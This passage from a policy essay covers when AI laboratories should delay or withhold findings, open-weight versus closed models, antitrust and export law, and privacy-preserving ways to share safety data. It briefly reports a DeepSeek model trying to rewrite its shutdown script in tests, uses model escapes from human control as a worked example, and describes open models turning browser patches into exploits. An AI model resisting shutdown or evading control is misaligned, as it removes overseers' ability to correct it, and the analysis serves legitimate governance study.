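An example with invented numbers shows when delaying publication does more good than harm. Suppose defenders need six months to protect themselves against a new finding, and publishing it today would let attackers do 10 units of harm in each of those months. The laboratory instead delays publication and tells the main defenders privately, so they can protect themselves just as quickly. Each month of delay does 2 units of harm, because other scientists cannot build on the finding and smaller defenders don't know about it. If no attacker discovers the finding independently, a six-month delay prevents a net 6 × (10 − 2) = 48 units of harm.

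Suppose attackers find it after n months and tell nobody. From then on the delay prevents no harm but still loses 2 units a month, so its value is 10n − 12. Waiting is worse than publishing immediately if n is less than 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

The laboratory cannot know n in advance, so in the next table attackers have a fixed chance of finding the result each month. A month counts as protected only if they have not found it by the end of that month.

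| Chance of rediscovery each month | Protected months expected in a six-month delay | Value of a six-month delay | Best delay | Value of the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 38.3 | 6 months | 38.3 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4 months | 9.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −2.2 | 2 months | 3.5 |

If others are unlikely to rediscover the result, the laboratory should wait to publish until the defenders have finished their work. If the chance of rediscovery is 50% a month, a six-month delay does slightly more harm than good, but a two-month delay still helps because attackers are least likely to have the result in the early months.

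AI moves research towards the bottom of this table. Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find what experts had missed in two years, so another laboratory with an equally capable model might need only days once it thought of looking. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in internet cryptography separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. If every frontier developer did this, the monthly chance of rediscovery would fall, except among people who can use open-weight models without such safeguards.

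Faster AI can also help defenders finish sooner. If they needed two months instead of six, a two-month delay would cover the whole dangerous period. This is the hope behind Glasswing and OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urged a rapid effort to fix old weaknesses before capable attack tools became widespread.

Waiting to publish can do more harm than it seems to, for example when a finding affects encryption. The NSA has warned that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Each month that an organisation does not know it should change its encryption, it sends more data that someone may eventually decode. If a finding has no fix, such as a better way to fake a voice, no delay would give defenders enough time, and the laboratory has to consider whether to publish the method at all.

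### How the procedure can fail

A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its abilities, so companies have a reason to exaggerate those abilities, and rumours can exaggerate them too. Late in November 2026 an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a page where CIRG's statement would appear. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how speculation spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, and how Elon Musk said he had heard the rumours too. Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was examining such claims. The statement, published the same day, concerned the lattice results, which threatened no system in use.

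Disclosing too little caused more confusion two days later. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of systems holding secret government information to speed up their switch to new encryption because of new mathematical discoveries. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the NSA did not specify which cryptographic systems the discoveries affected. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they had not seen the findings, and the companies confirmed on 5 December that weaknesses existed.

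*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critique by a privacy and security researcher, describes what outsiders did in the meantime. One engineer worked out a likely target from the wording of the government's guidance, and a well-known cryptographer passed on a tip from a source. Attackers could read both, while ordinary defenders still had no reliable account of what to fix first. Soghoian fears that a rushed change could take important systems offline. A notice that named the affected systems and gave a deadline, but left out the method, might have avoided much of this, though it would have told attackers where to look.

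Secrecy can also benefit the people who impose it. The NSA, for example, breaks codes, so it may gain from a weakness that nobody else repairs. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, but nobody without access to classified information can answer that. In December the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Soghoian, citing Reuters, says the agency had already stopped the laboratories' work on cryptography and wanted security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at future findings.

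Such rules would make international review very difficult. Foreign experts could rarely get the clearances, and a rival government would see early American access to a finding as a chance for the United States to attack first. An international body could let a government see a finding early on condition that defenders in every member country were told about it by a fixed date. The United States would then have to give up a possible intelligence advantage, and China would have to do the same with findings from its own laboratories. Companies can also misuse secrecy by citing safety to protect a profitable method.

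Leaks become more likely as more people take part. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, NDTV relayed an Axios report that named the unreleased model and described the company's private warnings to the government. What a company leaves out can also be revealing, much as the missing fission papers were to Georgy Flerov. In October 2026 Birch highlighted an observation that OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematics papers included none on cryptography. Birch also pointed to reports that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break cryptography. Six weeks later the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses. A review body could limit leaks by showing each reviewer only what they need, but fewer people could then catch a mistake.

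A single laboratory can also end a delay by publishing, as Joliot-Curie's did in 1939. Laboratories would have one less motive to do this if they could prove they were first without publishing, and other members could publish as soon as anyone broke the agreement. A coordinating body could also stop warning the offender early about flaws in the offender's products. The threat of losing those warnings might restrain a large software company, but it would not have stopped Gokaslan and Cohen, who had no products to protect.

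## Deciding what should stay open

Delayed results are eventually published, but laboratories might do better to never publish some results and to publish others immediately. AI companies used to lean towards publishing. In 2017, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that by 2023 Anthropic said it rarely published capability research, and DeepMind's chief executive had suggested that open publication might have to end. The debate is now mostly about whether to release model weights, because Chinese companies release the weights of some of the world's best models for free.

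### The case for openness

Outsiders may be better than a developer at judging whether its system is safe. Bostrom points out that a team soon learns if its AI is less capable than it hoped, because the AI fails at its tasks. Feedback about safety is rarer, so a team can fool itself more easily. Outside researchers also have less money at stake. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI reported in late November 2026 that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who doubts such a figure can repeat the test without asking permission.

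Weights alone do not allow full replication, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can study what these models do, but they cannot rebuild them to find out why. A public consortium in Switzerland, by contrast, released its model's weights, data and training code.

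Open models also reach people whom companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model from abroad. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A laboratory in Nairobi that relied on Fable would have lost access overnight.

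Some supporters of openness fear a monopoly more than misuse. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers proprietary systems a greater short-term danger to society than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) also called the fear of concentrated power justified, although it was written for people worried about AI safety.

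The best argument for openness between rivals is that each can check the other's work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI concluded that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but well behind the best closed American models. The US government would probably not have accepted a Chinese assurance to that effect. Such tests provide limited reassurance because a company can publish one model and keep a better one private. Chinese testers also have no comparable way to examine an American model that its developer has not released.

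### The case for limits

Unlike a decision to withhold something, publication cannot be reversed. Wasil and colleagues think this difference should count when nobody knows how dangerous a release is. It matters most for model weights, because once a criminal has downloaded them, the developer can no longer cut off access or keep the safeguards in place.

Two kinds of openness can be more dangerous together than either is alone. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before the finished update reaches users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Publishing the repairs was much safer when a skilled person needed days or weeks to work out an attack from a repair.

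Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, replies that defenders need these tools too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. He thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model the same day, while most hospitals have to wait for their suppliers.

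Published methods also help every competitor. Wasil and colleagues believe the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, sped up the spread of similar models by attracting publicity and revealing how the model worked. As more groups become able to build a dangerous system, the outcome depends increasingly on the least careful of them, because one group could release it even if all the others were cautious. This argument for secrecy assumes that the leading groups are the careful ones, and Wasil and colleagues accept that concentrating power in a few companies that were not careful would be undesirable.

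### Why the short run and the long run differ

Bostrom accepts much of the case for openness in the near term. Sharing existing software costs almost nothing and lets more people use it, and he expects faster progress in ordinary AI to do more good than harm. He is less sure about a rule forcing every company to be open, because companies might invest less in research if competitors could copy the results freely. This is less of a problem when a single developer chooses to publish more, which may well speed up progress.

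His long-run concern is whether the builders of superintelligence can control it and will use it for the common good. Sharing algorithms removes one of the main differences between competitors, so more of them come close to building it at the same time. Suppose a safety method needs six months of work after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with rivals close behind would lose its lead by doing so. It could also fall behind if its safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He thinks losing the room to accept such delays and slowdowns matters more than any general speeding up of AI.

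His conclusions differ by what the developer shares:

| What is open | Near-term effect | Effect when superintelligence is close |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Useful techniques spread quickly and cheaply | Rivals draw level, and the leader can no longer afford to pause |
| Safety methods | Every developer can use and test them | Still good, unless they reveal too much about capabilities |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Better planning, but possibly a more intense race or a state takeover of the leading project |
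| Goals and governance | Outsiders can judge what a project is for | More trust, and less pressure to cut corners if rivals expect to share the benefits |

Openness may not spread power evenly. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computing power has the advantage, and that is usually a rich company or a government. If the last step is instead one clever idea that builds on shared knowledge, a small group could take that step and win. Bostrom also doubts that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, since systems built from the same public code may share the same flaw.

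A laboratory could publish freely while superintelligence is far off and stop when it is near. This would bring the early benefits of openness with few drawbacks, but it would defeat one purpose of openness, which is to reassure rivals. They have no reason to relax if a company can withdraw its promise to share at the decisive moment. OpenAI, for example, began with openness in its name, but by 2024 it was keeping most of the method behind o1 secret.

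Bostrom's worry about closer races also depends on leaders using their lead for safety. Brundage found that companies cut the time for outside testing, which suggests that they often use a lead for something else. But Anthropic kept Mythos-class models off general sale for nine weeks in 2026, which shows that a lead can allow at least a short pause.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He took the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a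 better open model comes out, so a single figure can mislead.

The gap also depends on the skill and the test. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a larger gap where the questions were secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both compared the hacking skills of Z.ai's models with those of earlier closed models.

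| Comparison | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general ability (Raschka, December 2026) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, general ability (Raschka, December 2026) | 177 days |
| Average lag in general ability since January 2026 (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI, mid-2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
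| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with secret questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the closed laboratories' real lead is longer than they show.

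Chinese developers lead among open models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, handles only part of the market, and its customers like to compare prices.

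### What Beijing and Washington have done

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give models away. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention helps start-ups find investors and staff. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for the companies to serve many users themselves, so they benefit when others run the models. Beijing gains influence abroad and can undercut expensive American companies.

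In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support for openness, since Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. That summer China's Ministry of Commerce was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Under a tiered system that a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed in May, developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay closed or inside China.

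In October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting tools that write malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies have also begun to set limits. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that a model approved for its online service would need separate approval before anyone could download it. The company will compare each candidate for release with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to selected research institutions in China, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

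American officials have worried mainly about the Chinese models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, they revived several ideas for discouraging use of these models, including procurement rules and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had already considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American customers without a licence, but it had not done so by mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

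The White House asks developers to submit certain closed models for testing before release, but The Next Web reported in August that this voluntary scheme did not cover open models. If the aim is to prevent harm, open models need testing more, because a company cannot withdraw them once they are released. The exemption makes more sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

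### Whether open weights calm the race

Open weights could make the race less intense because losing it would matter less. Bostrom expects developers to care less about speed if they will share in AI's benefits no matter who builds it first. This argument is most convincing for countries with no realistic chance of leading. Open models give them much of what they would get from Stafford and Trager's pact, in which the leader hands over older discoveries and the laggard stops racing.

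Open weights are more likely to intensify the race among the leading companies. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. If a free model is as good as the one a closed company sold last season, the company can charge a high price only for something newer, so it has a reason to release sooner.

Open models also shorten the time a leader can pause without losing its lead. If a developer 93 days ahead stopped for the six months in Bostrom's example, open models that kept up their pace would pass it halfway through and finish about three months ahead. However, they might not keep up their pace. In October Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation. If the developers of open models rely heavily on distillation, they would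 slow down when the leader stopped releasing anything new to copy.

Keeping models closed does not remove the fear either. The closed model Mythos alarmed Beijing at least as much as the open Kimi K3 alarmed Washington. Chinese officials worried that the United States would use Mythos against Chinese software, and the founder of the security company 360 said that China needed its own Mythos. Each government was reacting mainly to what the other side's model could do. Open release still mattered because it gave everyone access to Kimi K3, including companies and states that had not been in the race.

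### Four middle courses and their costs

**Publishing safety work and withholding capability work** is the policy closest to Bostrom's own conclusions. One problem is that the two kinds of research overlap. Another is that a company that forbids publication may lose good researchers to one that allows it. They want to publish because papers build their reputations, and Bostrom thinks the most able young researchers care most about this. Outside scientists would also have to trust many safety results without checking them, because they could not test a method on the model the company designed it for.

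**Giving vetted researchers access** solves that problem for those who pass the vetting. A company can let them study a model closely, or even retrain it, without handing over the weights. So far, vetting has tended to follow national borders. In July 2026 Mythos was available only to trusted American organisations, and MiniMax chose Chinese institutions. The Trump administration had also begun to dictate who could use the newest American models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that it approved releases. A Brazilian or Indian laboratory could be excluded from both systems. An international body could instead judge applicants by their project and their security, but the American and Chinese governments would have to give up their new power to decide who gets access.

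**Releasing older models** would give outsiders something to study without helping the leading rivals much. American companies mostly keep even their outdated models closed, and they would object because customers still pay for some of them and competitors could learn from the design. A release adds little danger if people can already download something as capable. That comparison should use the model's most dangerous skill, because a six-month-old model may be ordinary overall and still beat every open model at hacking. If each developer releases whatever is only slightly more dangerous than the best open model, every release raises the limit for the next one. DeepSeek cannot prevent this alone, but developers could prevent it by sharing a fixed limit on how dangerous an open model can be.

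**Filtering the training data** protects a model after release better than most other safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues call it the hardest for users to remove. It works best for specialised material such as instructions for making a pathogen, though a user who has the missing text can still paste it into a prompt. It works poorly for hacking, because models learn to write, repair and attack software from much the same code. The developer must also decide what to filter before training, and correcting a mistake may require expensive retraining. Biologists who study dangerous diseases would get a less useful model, which is a real loss in countries where those diseases are common and experts are few.

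Researchers outside the leading countries can fairly complain that all four courses leave the decision to somebody else, but they do not need the largest models for everything. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing, and the most capable ones can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Small models are often more useful to a poor university, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Restricting only the most capable new weights would therefore not affect most work with small models. These researchers would not be well served by a rule that made everyone publish everything, either. The Māori broadcaster, for example, wrote its licence to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

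## Sharing without giving away commercial and state secrets

A company can agree that its rivals ought to know about a safety finding and still refuse to tell them. The finding may reveal how the company trains its models, or the law may forbid sending it abroad.

### Why the leading laboratories publish less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, 175 billion, and the mix of text in the training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind, long known for publishing freely, later tightened its rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had held back work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors', and a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person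 close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so new secrecy does not account for all of the fall.

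A training method that any competitor can copy earns its inventor little, and investors are paying for a lead. Companies also have good reason to doubt their own security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level security scale from RAND. In 2024 no developer had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and keeping out a foreign state requires stronger security than that. Until security improves, the easiest way for companies to protect their secrets is to share them with fewer people.

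A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the other's answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Outsiders can't easily check such accusations, because the accuser holds the account records and has a commercial interest in the dispute. The legal position is also unclear, because distillation usually breaks a company's terms of service, but the company chose to sell the answers.

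Defenses against distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, also hide information from safety researchers. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full reasoning would help competitors copy the model because it shows how to reach an answer. Safety researchers would also check it for signs that the model planned to deceive someone.

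### What OpenAI's loss record gave away

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, figures that laboratories rarely share. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

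*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for one recent model. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a 37% chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8.

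Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood. He thought shared safety measures were more urgent, and proposed common limits on loss that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

Competitors did learn something from OpenAI's disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from the later stages of training, including the methods behind reasoning models. This information would have been very useful to a competitor deciding where to spend its computing power in 2024. By late 2026 it was mostly out of date, so OpenAI gave up less by revealing it.

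The record also helped outsiders judge how fast AI was advancing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

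The record cannot show why the pace changed. One ordinary explanation, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the new pace is catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the bend in the curve, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small. These explanations would lead a government to very different conclusions about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

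OpenAI kept its methods, training data and the size of its training runs secret. The test text came from its own code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Outsiders also can't easily compare the scores with another company's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss (the sum of −ln p) of 90 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that splits it into 120 scores 0.75.

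Loss also does not measure the effects of the later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's disclosure thus prompted one from its closest competitor, without a treaty or exemption. The curves show how quickly each company is improving but not which is ahead, and in a close race that would be riskier to reveal.

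### What the law allows

Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that publishes a training method loses this protection permanently. If it shows the method to a competitor under a confidentiality agreement, it keeps the protection but may have to prove misuse in a foreign court. A coordinating body would need such agreements with every member and a record of who had read what.

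Competition law has caused the most argument. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification, and weigh the good and bad effects of others under the "rule of reason". Telling a competitor about a flaw in its model is unlikely to cause legal trouble. In 2014 the US competition authorities took that view of sharing information about cyber threats. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, since customers get less than competition would have given them, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cut-price engineering endangered the public.

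In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the Commission did not object to the three companies agreeing on a standard opening for the tank that held the cleaning fluid.

By September 2026 the dispute had reached the AI companies. Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for them to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

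The Trump administration has been unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response to their request for a broad exemption. A "moat" here is anything that keeps smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

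Most lawyers in the debate think AI companies can work together on safety without an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from competition experts, and hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. Their most common suggestion was official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that stifled competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the companies suggest.

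They are probably right about a body that only passes on warnings and test methods. Common limits on training are a harder case. Pachocki wants an industry standard that developers commit to, whereas Kaplan describes limits that each laboratory would adopt individually. The difference matters legally because a company may slow down on its own but may not be free to agree with competitors to do so. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies made voluntary safety commitments in the White House Accord of 29 September, but a president's approval does not by itself protect an agreement from competition law. A limit set by legislation would protect companies, because those that kept to it would be obeying the law.

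**Export controls** cover knowledge as well as goods. An American company may need a licence to explain a controlled technology to a foreign national, even at its own office in California. But most published information is exempt, so a researcher may be free to publish a method but not to send it privately to a colleague in Beijing. This discourages narrow, confidential sharing, which is the safest kind for many findings. China's proposed controls on 23 AI technologies could put its laboratories in a similar position. A new body would have few procedures to copy because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, governments reveal little about how they manage these risks when they cooperate with rivals.

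Classification can rule out sharing. American officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so most company research starts out unclassified. The main exceptions are nuclear weapons design and patent applications under secrecy orders. But a company's work can become classified once it involves government secrets. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration worked around this in 2025. The agency, which had tested Claude in a secure setting, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside that setting. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which caught about 95% of dangerous nuclear questions in a trial on artificial examples. The company offered to share the approach with other developers.

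### The American measures of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how much control it has over what companies share and with whom. An executive order set out plans for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a ban on foreign users, which led the company to withdraw Fable and Mythos everywhere until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

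In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

These measures concerned access to finished models, and a report on how a model failed might have met less resistance. Even so, an American company can hardly promise a foreign safety institute regular access to its models if its own government can cancel that access in a day. A Chinese company would have to assume that anything it told an American competitor might reach the US government. An agreement between companies would need written permission from both governments to share particular kinds of information, obtained before anyone had something urgent to send.

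### Ways to share less than everything

The table compares five ways to share part of what a company knows.

| Method | What stays hidden | What can leak | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The report, from everyone outside the forum | Members may learn which company found a problem | American AI companies, since 2025 |
| Trusted third party that pools reports | Each company's own report | All of it, if someone robs or pressures the third party | Routine in aviation |
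| Anonymised summaries | Names, dates and models | The sender's identity, if few companies could have written the report | Routine in aviation |
| Secure rooms for outside testers | Weights and training methods | Scores, and whatever the testers remember | Some tests of frontier models |
| Cryptographic proof of one fact | Everything except that fact | The fact itself, and sometimes when it became true | Experiments, mostly on small models |

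Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to them, and worrying new capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to help each other detect distillation by Chinese developers, but that uncertainty about competition law limited what they exchanged. The forum had no Chinese members when its members signed the agreement. It is a useful channel between American competitors, but it does little to reassure the Chinese government.

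A pool that covered both countries would need either a third party both trust or a method that requires less trust. For example, three laboratories might want to know how many times in total their models have escaped human control, without any of them revealing its own count. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two laboratories.

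| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 40 | −58 | 25 | 7 |
| Laboratory B | −13 | 30 | −15 | 2 |
| Laboratory C | 5 | 21 | −14 | 12 |
| Total | 32 | −7 | −4 | 21 |

Each laboratory adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that total. The three totals add up to 21, the true number of incidents, and no laboratory has seen another's count. But if A and B share their counts, they can subtract them from 21 to find C's. A laboratory can also lie about its count at the start. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing one another their payrolls.

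Totals don't give enough detail to examine some facts. For these, a company can let testers work on its premises or computers and check what information they take away. METR, for example, has written a report on Anthropic in full and redacted versions. Readers of a redacted report have to trust that nobody removed the worst parts, so the testers should be free to say publicly whether the cuts changed their conclusions.

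A sealed computer can also protect the testers' secrets. Its chips keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The company loads its model's weights, the testers load their questions, both sides approve the program, and the computer releases only the score. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small, old model and harmless questions. Scores can still reveal some secret information, particularly if testers may run unlimited tests, so the two sides would have to agree on a limit.

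Cryptographic proofs reveal the least information. Belfield describes a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that this exact model gave a certain answer, without revealing its weights. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo did this for a model with 13 billion weights, and each proof took up to 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to a thousand test questions one after another would take more than ten days, and frontier models are much larger. For now, such proofs suit a few important facts, but routine testing still needs people both sides trust.

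### How airlines share their mistakes

Airlines compete for the same passengers but share a lot of safety data. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

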